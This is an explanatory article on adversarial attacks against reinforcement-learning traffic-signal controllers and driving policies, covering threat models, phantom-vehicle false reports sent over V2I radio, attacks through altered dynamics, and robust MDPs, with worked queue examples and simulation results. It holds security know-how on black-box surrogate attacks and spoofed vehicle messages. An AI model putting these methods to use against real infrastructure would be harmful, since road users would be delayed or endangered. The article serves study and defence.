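# Attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers through their environment, in traffic signals and automated driving

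## Learned controllers and the routes by which they can be attacked

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a process and acts on it, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or the roadside cabinet that switches traffic lights. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for controllers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the program learns its own rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have applied this method to traffic signals and to automated driving. Both kinds of controller respond to conditions on public roads, which anyone can use. An attacker who cannot alter the software may still cause it to make a bad decision, even when it runs as designed, by changing the traffic around it or the data about that traffic.

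### Reinforcement learning at one intersection

In reinforcement learning, the learning program, or agent, receives a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) that rates the resulting change. Lei, Ye and colleagues' (2023) survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning illustrates these terms with a self-driving car, whose environment consists of the road, the signs and the other vehicles. A traffic signal is an easier first example because it has only a handful of possible actions.

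Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained a controller on a simulated copy of a real four-way junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds the controller receives sixteen numbers, which are the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight incoming lanes. A neural network uses these numbers to choose one of eight phases, each a set of non-conflicting movements that receive green together. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. If the network picks a new phase, the signal shows three seconds of yellow and then seven seconds of green. If it picks the current phase, the green continues for another ten seconds.

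The reward measures how much traffic improved over the interval. Saleh and colleagues add the fall in waiting time, summed over the lanes and divided by 200 seconds, to the fall in total queue length, divided by 40 vehicles. If total waiting time drops from 300 seconds to 240 and total queue length from 30 vehicles to 24, the reward is 0.30 plus 0.15, or 0.45. If the queues grew instead, the reward could be negative. Training makes the network more likely to choose phases that lead to a high total reward over time, so a phase that clears one short queue at once may be worse than one that keeps a long queue from spilling back.

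Unlike most other machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, a learned controller influences the inputs it receives next. If a traffic signal gives green to an empty road, the queue on the busy road grows, and that queue is part of the observations that follow. The effects of errors therefore accumulate in the street, and the controller has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices.

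Saleh and colleagues froze the policy after training and then attacked it. A frozen policy no longer learns, so a controller that makes poor choices under attack will keep making them for as long as the attacker supplies the same kind of input. The reward cannot correct these choices because it is used only during training.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, give the policy the number of vehicles in each lane and the number of seconds each current green has lasted. Their reward is the negative of the total delay. The software lets the network choose only phase pairs that standard signal-timing rules, such as minimum greens and clearance intervals, allow at that moment. These rules matter for security because they prevent some bad actions regardless of the input.

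### Types of signal control and their data

How much an attacker can achieve with false traffic data depends first on how much the signal relies on live data. A fixed-time signal uses none, because engineers set its green times in advance from historical counts, usually with different plans for different hours and days. The signal repeats these plans regardless of who is waiting, so a false report of a queue cannot alter them. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, fixed-time operation is also immune to detector failure because it uses no detectors. However, the signal cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic, and it tends to waste time at isolated intersections where vehicles arrive at random.

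Actuated control, which Kwesiga and colleagues describe as the prevailing practice, adds detectors and a few hand-written rules. A vehicle over a detector places a call for its phase. The green lasts at least a minimum time, then ends when there is a long enough gap between arriving vehicles or when it reaches a maximum time. FHWA notes that the maximum also guards against long greens caused by a broken detector. It would limit greens extended by fake vehicles in the same way.

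The National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines an adaptive system as one that does not operate with time-of-day plans. The widely deployed systems SCOOT and SCATS use traffic-flow models and detector data to continually adjust the cycle length (the time for a full round of phases), the split (each phase's share of the cycle) and the offset (the lag between greens at neighbouring signals). Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* that the detector data first travel to a central system, which computes timings and sends them back to the local controllers.

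Learned control does not need a flow model. The controller learns its policy from experience of (simulated) traffic, which *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) presents as an advantage where demand shifts too much for fixed or actuated timing to keep up. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison. In the Cologne simulation, Saleh and colleagues' learned controller kept the average wait to 5.3 seconds, against 38.9 seconds for a fixed-time plan. Kwesiga and colleagues compared theirs with a well-tuned actuated signal at a hypothetical intersection, and average delay fell by 11 to 32 percent depending on the movement. They also found that a policy trained on a single demand pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially, while one trained on varied patterns held up. They do not consider learned control in general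 ready for use in the field.

All of these systems except fixed-time control need live data, and some sources are easier for an outsider to reach than others. Wire loops in the pavement detect vehicles above them. Feng and colleagues rate the loops as lower risk because they do not transmit by radio, whereas newer detectors that pick up Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signals have proved vulnerable. Video cameras count vehicles from images, and the newest source of data is the vehicles themselves.

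A connected vehicle broadcasts its position and motion by radio. In the United States, the standard format is the Basic Safety Message. According to *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal Systems Basic Safety Message*, a federal dataset description, every message carries latitude, longitude, elevation, heading, speed and acceleration, and a vehicle usually sends about ten a second. A roadside unit at the intersection receives these messages and, according to training material from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), broadcasts the current signal phase and timing along with a description of the road's geometry. Engineers call this exchange vehicle-to-infrastructure communication, or V2I, and use V2X for the wider family that includes messages between vehicles.

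Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication turns each vehicle into a sensor that its owner controls. Digital signatures let the roadside unit reject senders without valid credentials, but they don't ensure that a message is true. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a flaw in a vehicle's onboard unit exposed its security certificates. An attacker with those certificates could alter the messages and still send them under a legitimate identity.

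Current American projects use the technology for narrower jobs than the research assumes. ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* describes a deployment in Maricopa County, Arizona, with 750 equipped intersections and about 400 equipped vehicles, including emergency, freight and transit fleets. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas and Utah in July and August 2026 that featured green lights on request for emergency vehicles, priority for buses, and warnings of red-light violations. Four hundred vehicles across a county could hardly supply the queue length of every lane, which the Cologne controller takes as input. A signal that relied on V2I alone to measure queues would need many more equipped vehicles or a way to estimate the unequipped ones.

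### What a driving policy observes and does

The same four terms describe a learned driver. The observation may be a camera image or a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. The action is a steering angle and a throttle or brake level or, in a coarser design, a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Designers typically reward progress along the route and penalise collisions. A learned driver makes decisions many times a second, more often than a signal controller, and the most important part of its environment is other drivers, who react to what the vehicle does.

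Unlike most traffic signals, most automated vehicles combine several modules: one finds objects in the sensor data, another predicts how they will move, another plans a path, and another converts the path into steering and braking. Only some of these modules are learned, and not necessarily by reinforcement learning. Which ones are learned varies between makers. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) distinguish two weaknesses. A perception module may misread a road sign that carries an adversarial sticker, and a driving policy may fail to cope when other vehicles behave unexpectedly, even if it has observed them accurately. An attack that works on a driving policy alone may not work on a complete vehicle, because another module may filter the policy's input or override its action.

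### The input, the reports and the physical world

An attacker can reach a controller of either sort by three routes. One is the input attack, which changes the numbers or pixels as they enter the policy. Typically the attacker computes which tiny change to each value would most disturb the network's output, and caps the size of the change so that the altered input stays close to the original. Input attacks are easy to stage in a simulator. Schott and colleagues observe that they require only modifying a vector on its way into a function, which any simulated environment permits, whereas an attack on the surroundings requires changing the environment itself. In a real vehicle or signal cabinet, the attacker would have to tamper with the equipment between the sensor and the network.

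In a false-report attack, the attacker sends false data through a channel meant for outsiders, without tampering with the equipment. For example, a transmitter near the intersection broadcasts messages for nonexistent vehicles, which raises the vehicle count for a lane.

A physical attack changes the world around the controller, as when a car brakes sharply in front of an automated vehicle or blocks its lane. The sensors may report this accurately, and the difficulty is in responding. Schott and colleagues describe such cases as changes to the dynamics of the environment. For example, a lane change that would normally end in a gap ends beside another car because that car sped up. The sign with the sticker is also a physical attack, but it causes harm through misperception.

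Papers do not use these labels consistently. Lei and colleagues count inserting a false car into the scene as an "environmental" attack, and define such attacks by their effect on the agent's perception. They also describe attacks on the reward and attacks on the action, in which someone overrides the chosen manoeuvre. An attacker needs access to the system to override a manoeuvre. Tampering with the reward can corrupt a policy that is still learning, but has no effect on one that has finished training.

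False reports are a borderline case. Schott and colleagues mainly distinguish changes to what the agent observes from changes to how the world behaves. A corrupted observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. By that test a false report belongs with input attacks, since an invented vehicle occupies no road space and the message does not itself change the true queues. But the report comes from a participant in the environment, through a channel that the controller's designers opened on purpose, and when the controller responds, it reallocates real green time. In the simulation of Saleh and colleagues, reports of up to ten extra vehicles in each of two lanes raised the attacked approach's share of green time from 46 to 66 percent. Vehicles on the other three approaches then waited longer, and their queues entered the controller's later observations as accurate data.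 Feng and colleagues call this an "indirect attack", because the attacker influences the signal's decision without operating the signal.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can change, and what they want to achieve. Results from two studies are comparable only as far as their threat models match.

Attackers are usually classed as white-box if they have the controller's internal parameters and black-box if they do not. A white-box attacker can compute the most damaging change directly. Few real attackers would have this access, but assuming it helps defenders estimate roughly how bad an attack could get and decide which weaknesses to repair first. A black-box attacker has to work from the controller's behaviour. One common method is to record the controller's inputs and actions, train a substitute network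 to imitate it, and plan the attack against the substitute. This method relies on the two networks sharing weaknesses.

Traffic signals are unusually exposed to attackers who train a substitute for the controller, because the lights are public by design. Feng and colleagues point out that vehicle messages and signal timings are also broadcast openly, so an attacker within range could collect the system's complete input and output. Saleh and colleagues assume an attacker with much less information, who trains the substitute on the queues and waits of only one approach. This attacker still receives the index of the phase that the controller has selected, which a person watching a single set of lights could not always infer.

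Attackers' goals divide broadly into disruption, which means delaying everyone, or at least everyone else, and private gain, which means getting a green light. Feng and colleagues expect selfish attacks to stay small, because they matter only near the attacker's own vehicle and only until it has passed. Disruption can go on much longer, since a transmitter does not have to be on the road. Feng and colleagues also list causing collisions as a goal, but consider it hard to achieve through false data because a separate unit in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting movements from getting green together, whatever timing plan the software produces. Automated driving has no equally simple safeguard, and a crash is an obvious objective there. Schott and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it merely lowers the victim's reward and targeted if it seeks a particular outcome, and their example of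 such an outcome is the vehicle crashing.

The realism of published attacks varies most in the limits they set on what the attacker can change. An attack is realizable if a person outside the system could bring about the change it requires. Saleh and colleagues include this requirement in their method by allowing the attacker only to raise the reported queue on one approach, up to a fixed number of vehicles per lane. The attacker can report enough fake vehicles to outnumber the real ones, but cannot remove real vehicles or alter reports from other approaches. An input attack on the same controller would have none of these restrictions. It could lower one queue, raise another and shift a waiting time by a fraction of a second, a combination that no vehicle on the street might be able to produce.

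Attacks through the physical world are not always feasible. The survey by Schott and colleagues includes a class of attacks that move the surrounding vehicles after the driving policy has chosen its action but before the action takes effect. A simulator can move the vehicles instantly, but a hostile driver would have to drive to the new position. Another of the survey's examples is changing the speed of a nearby vehicle, which a driver can do within the limits of the engine and brakes.

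Realizability also depends on system details that a study may have to assume. A vehicle with one set of credentials would normally count as one vehicle. To appear as twenty, an attacker needs either twenty identities (a Sybil attack) or control of a device that reports the total for a whole approach. Saleh and colleagues allow for either, and state that they do not claim one authenticated vehicle could pass as many by itself. Whether their attacker could be a lone driver or would need many stolen credentials therefore depends on how the intersection counts vehicles.

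## Formal models of an attack through the environment

Researchers usually describe these attacks as changes to a Markov decision process. Different attacks change different parts of the process, and the part that changes largely determines how much damage is possible and whether better data would prevent it. A hand calculation for an intersection with only two queues is enough to show this.

### The Markov decision process

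A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a starting state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine these chances, so earlier history adds nothing. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measures a policy π by its expected discounted return:

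R(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the first step, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose a signal controls two approaches, N and E, with four vehicles waiting on N and eight on E. In each interval, the signal gives green to one approach, up to five vehicles leave it, and then two vehicles arrive on each approach. The policy is a rule instead of a neural network, and it serves the approach with the longer reported queue, or E in a tie. The reward is minus the number of vehicles waiting at the end of the interval. The example is deterministic, so every transition probability is zero or one.

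With honest reports, E gets the first green. Five vehicles leave E and two join each queue, leaving six vehicles on N and five on E, a total of 11. The total then falls to 10 and 9, reaches six after the seventh interval, and stays there as the green alternates between the approaches.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward. The Bellman equation breaks it into the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

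V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The sums run over the possible actions and next states. In the example, only one of each is possible, so the equation reduces to V(4, 8) = −11 + γV(6, 5).

### A false observation with the true dynamics intact

A real controller acts on a possibly incomplete observation of the state. Saleh and colleagues note that their Cologne controller does not observe the current phase or the signal's internal timers, so its task is, strictly speaking, a partially observable MDP. This model adds an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. In their survey, Schott and colleagues represent false data as a change to this function alone.

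If o is the unaltered observation and δ the attacker's addition, the controller chooses its action from π(a | o + δ). The real vehicles still move according to P(s′ | s, a), and the reward still depends on the true queues. Input attacks and false-report attacks share this form and differ only in which values of δ are possible.

Suppose an attacker adds ten phantom vehicles to every report from N. In the first interval the controller compares 14 vehicles for N with 8 for E and gives N the green. N has only four real vehicles, so the green could have served one more. E's queue grows to ten, and the total number of vehicles waiting is 12. In the second interval the controller compares 12 with 10 and serves N again, although only two vehicles are waiting there, and the total rises to 14. In the third interval both reports are 12, E gets the green, and the total falls to 13.

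Over the next five intervals the totals are 13, 15, 14, 14 and 13, and the same queues then repeat every five intervals. The total averages 13.8 vehicles, compared with six under honest reports. Once the honest case has settled, the excess stays between seven and nine vehicles.

The excess stops growing because the controller also counts E's real vehicles. When E's queue is ten vehicles longer than N's, E gets the green despite the phantom vehicles. E gets two greens in each five-interval cycle, which at five vehicles per green is just enough to clear its ten arrivals. N gets three greens but has too few vehicles to use them fully. N's average queue falls only slightly, from 3 vehicles without the attack to 2.8, while E's rises from 3 to 11.

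This limit holds only because the number of phantoms is fixed and the rule responds to a queue of any length. If the attacker could always report more phantoms than E had vehicles, E would never get a green and its queue would grow by two every interval. A trained network might also fail to respond properly to a queue longer than any in its training. On a real road, even a bounded queue can disrupt traffic if it reaches back into the previous junction.

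The attack can also be modeled as a change to the controller's rule, with its data left accurate. A controller that receives reports of ten phantom vehicles on N behaves exactly like one that receives the true queues and follows the rule "serve N unless E's queue is at least ten longer". False reports can therefore do no more harm than the worst policy the signal's software permits.

### Altered transition probabilities

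The second kind of attack changes the transition probabilities P and may leave the observations correct. The survey by Schott and colleagues also counts overriding the controller's action as this kind of attack, because the override changes which state follows from the action the controller chose. Unlike a false observation, a change to the dynamics at one step affects the rest of the trajectory even if the controller's decisions stay the same.

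Suppose a stopped vehicle partly blocks the road beyond E's stop line, so only two vehicles can leave E on each green. All reports are now true, and the signal still serves the longer queue. The table shows the real queues for eight intervals in each case.

| After interval | Honest reports: N + E | Ten phantoms on N: N + E | E obstructed: N + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 + 8 = 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
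| 1 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| 2 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 3 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| 4 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 11 = 13 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 13 = 15 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 |
| 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 12 = 22 |

The obstructed queues keep growing because demand exceeds capacity. An approach that receives two vehicles per interval and discharges five per green needs green for 2/5 of the time. Without the obstruction, the two approaches together need 2/5 + 2/5, or 4/5. The obstruction cuts one approach's discharge to two vehicles per green, which raises the total to 2/5 + 2/2, or 7/5. This is more than all the available time, so no policy can keep both queues from growing.

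A better policy can still slow the growth. Serving the longer queue is a poor rule here because it gives many greens to the blocked approach, and 128 vehicles are waiting after 100 intervals. The best possible rule would give N the 2/5 of the greens it needs and E the rest. The number of waiting vehicles would then grow by 0.8 per interval instead of about 1.14, but it would still exceed 90 after 100 intervals.

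Restoring true data would let the signal recover from the first attack. If a filter removed the phantoms at the peak total of 15 vehicles, the total would return to six within ten intervals. In the obstructed case, the controller had true data throughout, so recovery depends on moving the vehicle or rerouting traffic. Partial clearance may be enough. If E could discharge four vehicles per green, the required shares would total 2/5 + 2/4, or 0.9, which the signal could provide. If E could discharge only three, they would total about 1.07, which is more than the signal can provide.

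### A second agent with its own reward

The obstruction was a fixed change, but a hostile driver can decide at each step whether to block the road, based on the traffic and the signal's last action. To model this, researchers add a second decision-maker with its own actions and reward, which turns the MDP into a Markov game. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) write the transition probability as P(s′ | s, a, b), so the next state depends on both the controller's action a and the adversary's action b.

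In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. This suits an attacker who only wants to cause delay, but the reward for an attacker who wants a green light for himself would depend on his own waiting time. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier also describe a semi-cooperative version, in which the adversary's reward is αR_c − (1 − α)R_p, where R_p is the reward of the controller under attack, R_c is a bonus for keeping disturbances small, and α sets the balance between them. The bonus discourages the extreme and unrealistic disturbances that a purely hostile simulated adversary tends to produce.

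At the example intersection, the adversary might be a driver who can block E during some greens and let it discharge five vehicles during each of the others. If the signal gives N the 2/5 of greens it needs, E gets 3/5. Queues then stay bounded as long as the driver blocks less than 5/9 of E's greens, and grow without limit if the driver blocks more. The driver's reward could include a penalty for each interval spent in the road, to reflect risks such as arrest. A high enough penalty would keep the blocking below this threshold.

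If the victim's policy is frozen, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP in which only the attacker makes decisions. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses this reduction, treating the environment and the victim together as a new environment and the attacks as actions in it. An attacker with a good simulator can then find an attack by standard reinforcement learning. If both sides are learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and Schott, Hajri and Lamprier describe training such an adversary as complex and unstable.

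This third model also covers adversarial policies, in which an opponent acts as another participant and makes the victim fail through its behavior alone. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these policies from attacks that tamper with the environment or the observations.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Designers can also prepare for changed dynamics before an attack happens. In a robust MDP they do not commit to a single set of transition probabilities. They specify an uncertainty set U, which contains every version of P that they consider plausible, and look for the policy whose worst return over the set is highest:

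maximise over π the minimum over P in U of R(π, P)

The calculation resembles a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst P from the set. At the intersection, an engineer might have measured that E discharges four or five vehicles per green, depending on how many lorries are queued. The uncertainty set then contains both possibilities for each green on E.

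If the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, a worst-case version of the Bellman equation gives the best achievable value:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

U(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state probabilities after action a in state s. With four vehicles on N and eight on E, green for E leads either to queues of six and six, a total of 12, or to six and five, a total of 11. Green for N leads to two and ten. The equation becomes:

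V(4, 8) = max( min(−12 + γV(6, 6), −11 + γV(6, 5)), −12 + γV(2, 10) )

The adversary chooses the discharge in the inner minimum, and the controller chooses the green in the outer maximum. A computer can solve for V by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the correct values.

### What the guarantee covers

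If the true transition probabilities lie in U, the computed worst case is a lower bound on the chosen policy's expected return. Grand-Clément shows that when designers build U from data and it contains the true P with some probability, such as 95 percent, the bound holds with at least that probability.

The bound does not apply outside the set, because the calculation covered only cases within it. For example, the engineer's set contains discharges of four and five vehicles, but the intersection with the blocked lane discharges only two. Queues there may grow without limit, even under a policy with a proven worst case for the set. Engineers cannot determine how wide the set should be from records of ordinary traffic, because deliberate blockages are not a random sample of past delays caused by lorries and slow drivers.

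The guarantee also covers only what the model represents. In the example, the set describes how many vehicles leave E, which the ten phantoms on N do not affect. A policy designed for uncertain discharge could still act on the false reports. The bound applies to an average over possible trajectories, so a single trajectory could include a serious crash without violating it.

Widening the set to include a discharge of two extends the guarantee but worsens the guaranteed return. If there are four vehicles on N and eight on E, and only the next interval matters, green for E leaves 14 vehicles waiting in the worst case, while green for N always leaves 12, so the robust choice is N. If nobody is blocking the road, that choice leaves one more vehicle waiting than necessary. The wider set also doesn't remove the capacity problem, since a permanent obstruction of E still causes overload under every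 policy. Schott and colleagues warn in their survey that an extremely large set can produce a useless policy that gives every action the same probability in every state.

### The shape of the uncertainty set

The worst-case equation above depends on an assumption called rectangularity. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary makes a separate choice for each state-action pair. The weaker s-rectangularity, which *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes throughout, requires only that choices in different states be independent. The controller may then do better by choosing its action at random, so the maximum is taken over probabilities of actions instead of single actions.

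The rectangularity assumption fits some attacks better than others. A broken-down lorry reduces E's discharge in every state until someone tows it away. A rectangular set would also allow the discharge to be two when E's queue is eight and five when the queue is seven. A driver who moves in and out of the lane might produce that pattern, but a broken-down lorry cannot, so the rectangular calculation is more pessimistic than necessary for the lorry.

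The mathematics is much harder without rectangularity. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular sets lack the contracting Bellman operators that make repeated updates converge. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be computationally intractable when the set has no special structure.

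The best policy may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, but the controller does not know which is which. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 when γ = 0.9. A policy that remembers its first result can choose correctly from then on, which raises the guaranteed return to about 4.3. A signal could similarly use a record that E's last green discharged only two vehicles to infer that something is probably in the road.

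In the basic model, the adversary chooses P once, while the policy may react at every step. Modeling an attacker who also reacts requires time-varying probabilities or a game. Grand-Clément describes connections between rectangular robust MDPs and such games, but the size of the problem remains a practical obstacle. If each of the Cologne controller's eight queues could hold 0 to 40 vehicles, there would be about eight trillion combinations before counting waiting times. In their survey, Schott and colleagues consider an exact worst-case calculation intractable in most realistic applications. Researchers instead train an attacker to search for damaging situations, although failing to find any does not prove that none exist.

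### Early experiments with altered dynamics

Most early attacks on learned policies changed the policies' observations. Xiao and colleagues presented what they called the first targeted attack on the dynamics of a reinforcement-learning system. The attacker picked a state for the victim to end up in, such as a car off the road, and searched for a change in the simulated physics that would bring the victim there.

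The experiments used three simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, which simulate simple walking or hopping robots, the attacker could change the mass and inertia of the robot's body parts. In TORCS, a driving simulator, the attacker could change ten numbers describing road friction and bumps. Changes stayed within 10 percent of the original values. The attack was black-box, but the attacker could run the victim's policy.

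One version of the attack tried changes at random. The other trained a second reinforcement-learning agent to propose them and rewarded it for bringing the victim closer to the target state. The results are distances from that state, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

| Task | Random search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 |

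The learned search brought Hopper almost exactly to the target, but it reduced the remaining distance by only 9 percent in the driving task. The table has no measure of variation between runs, so the driving result is weak evidence that learning helped. Xiao and colleagues consider dynamics attacks a more realistic risk than changes to observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the controller. A real attacker would still have to resurface a road or make a similar physical change, and would probably need a simulator and a copy of the policy to work out which change to make.

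Schott, Hajri and Lamprier dispensed with the second agent. Their victim had two networks: one chose actions, and the other, called the critic, estimated the value of the current situation. The attack calculates which small change in the observation would reduce the critic's estimate fastest:

x′ = x − ε∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

Here x is the current observation, ∇V(x) is the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest, and ε is the size of the change. An input attack would only show the victim x′. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier instead rearranged the simulator so that x′ was the true observation. At the example intersection, this attack would add a ninth vehicle on E, whereas an input attack would only report one.

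The method was tested in FlappyBird, a simple game, and in HighwayEnv, where a learned driver on a four-lane highway tries to go fast without colliding. The attack shifted the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The results cover five random seeds, with 200 episodes each.

Against an undefended driver in HighwayEnv, small disturbances chosen with the critic did more damage than those chosen by adversaries trained with reinforcement learning, which had trouble learning when their actions made little difference. With large disturbances, the trained adversaries did more damage because they had learned to plan ahead. Moving the cars harmed the driver more than falsifying its observations with the same method. A variant designed to make the driver uncertain about its next action was less effective than the critic-based attack, since uncertainty does little harm when every action is safe.

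The work was meant for defence, and drivers trained against critic-based disturbances of size 0.05 coped best with denser traffic. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier require each altered state to be valid, but acknowledge that the traffic might never have reached it under the original dynamics, which is a clear weakness in a model of a real attacker.

### Later work on dynamics attacks

Some later research studied attacks during training. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Xu and colleagues that covertly controls state transitions while the victim is learning, and one by Bector and colleagues that steers a group of learning agents towards a common behaviour. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) presents an attack that randomises the transitions during training to minimise the information in the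 victim's experience about the real environment. These attacks require access to the training process, which someone standing beside a traffic signal with an already trained controller does not have.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers how strong a disturbance should be, and stresses that the effects of disturbances compound along a trajectory. Disturbances that are too strong can make the task impossible, leaving the policy nothing useful to learn, while ones that are too weak produce little robustness. Training a signal controller only on the permanently obstructed intersection would be too strong a disturbance, because the queues grow under every policy. The paper also describes a milder approach that draws a few environmental parameters, typically once per episode. This often gives more plausible changes than an adversary acting at every step.

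*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) avoids impossible states by allowing only static changes that the original environment could have reached by itself. Such changes may also occur without an attacker when the real environment differs from the training one, so the same test also measures how a policy copes with accidental differences.

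## Simulated attacks on reinforcement-learning traffic signals

In the Cologne experiment, Saleh and colleagues used a full traffic simulation to test an attack similar to the calculation with ten phantom vehicles on one of two queues. When the attacker could report up to ten extra vehicles in each of two lanes, the average waiting time rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. With up to twenty per lane, it rose to 27.2 seconds. A fixed-time plan at the same intersection gave 38.9 seconds, so the learned controller under attack still did better than a signal that ignores traffic. A simulation of four intersections in Minnesota seems to show the opposite, and the disagreement matters to any city considering replacing its timing plans with a learned controller.

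### One attacker on one approach

The controller in Cologne learned its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. The attacker is a vehicle or a roadside transmitter on the northern approach.

The attacker first observes two simulated episodes of honest traffic, recording the state of the northern lanes and the signal phase that follows. The attacker then uses these records to train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the phase. The surrogate receives four of the controller's sixteen inputs and predicts the phase correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a surrogate that receives all sixteen.

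The attacker then uses the surrogate to work out which false report would do the most to change the controller's decision. Saleh and colleagues define two possible goals. An attacker who wants disruption maximises

J = −log π̂(a* | o + δ)

Here π̂ is the surrogate's policy, o is the honest data from the northern lanes, δ is the set of phantom vehicles, and a* is the phase that the surrogate would choose without them. If the surrogate gives a* a probability of 0.8, J is about 0.22. If phantoms lower that probability to 0.1, J rises to about 2.3. To get a green light, an attacker instead maximises the log of the total probability of all phases that serve the northern approach. In each ten-second interval, the attacker changes δ in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises J. After every step, the attacker cuts the result back to what the threat model allows.

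The threat model caps the phantom vehicles at 4, 10 or 20 per northern lane, depending on the experiment. With two northern lanes, a cap of ten allows up to twenty phantoms on the approach. If the lanes hold three and two real vehicles, the controller may receive counts of thirteen and twelve. The attacker does not change the reported waiting times, although Saleh and colleagues consider them at least as easy to falsify and expect that falsifying them would strengthen the attack.

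Each result is an average over eight runs with different random traffic. A second attacker knew the state of all four approaches but could still falsify only the northern queues. It produced average waits of 16.7 seconds with ten phantoms per lane and 26.7 with twenty, close to the 15.4 and 27.2 seconds of the attacker with the restricted view. Saleh and colleagues formally tested whether the two attackers were equivalent to within two seconds, and the test did not confirm this at either budget. The better-informed attacker did about 1.5 seconds more damage at the lower budget and about 1.2 seconds less at the higher one. Extra information should not weaken an attacker who uses it well, so the second difference is probably noise or a side effect of the method. The attack plans only one interval ahead, and the report that most changes the next phase is not necessarily the one that causes the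 most delay.

The attack also worked with 20 percent less and 20 percent more traffic. Twenty phantoms per lane added 18 seconds to the average wait in both cases, compared with 22 seconds at normal demand. This multiplied the wait by 7.1 in the lighter traffic and by 3.2 in the heavier traffic. The ratios differ mainly because the average wait without phantoms was 2.9 seconds in the lighter traffic and 8.3 seconds in the heavier traffic.

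The controller behind these figures was unusually easy to mislead. Saleh and colleagues also trained five controllers from different random starting points and attacked each with ten phantoms per lane. The average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the results for the five ranged from 10.0 to 13.3. The 15.4 seconds in the main experiment is above that range, although they describe its controller only as "among the more susceptible". They also list as a limitation that all results come from a single trained controller, which contradicts the test on five. If the five are representative, the attack adds roughly two thirds as much delay to a typical controller of this design as it did in the main experiment.

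### What the attacker needs to know

Security researchers often assume that an attacker who knows more about a system can do more damage to it. Saleh and colleagues tested this in Cologne by comparing attackers on a "knowledge ladder", which runs from no knowledge of the controller to full access to its parameters. All but one of the attackers could only add vehicles to the northern queues.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average wait, ten per lane (s) | Average wait, twenty per lane (s) |
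|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Always report the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Surrogate, critical moments only | Northern lanes and phase | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Surrogate, most influential input | Northern lanes and phase | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| Surrogate, main method | Northern lanes and phase | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| White-box, same limits | Controller's parameters | 17.0 | – |
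| White-box, no realizability limits | Controller's parameters | 56.4 | – |

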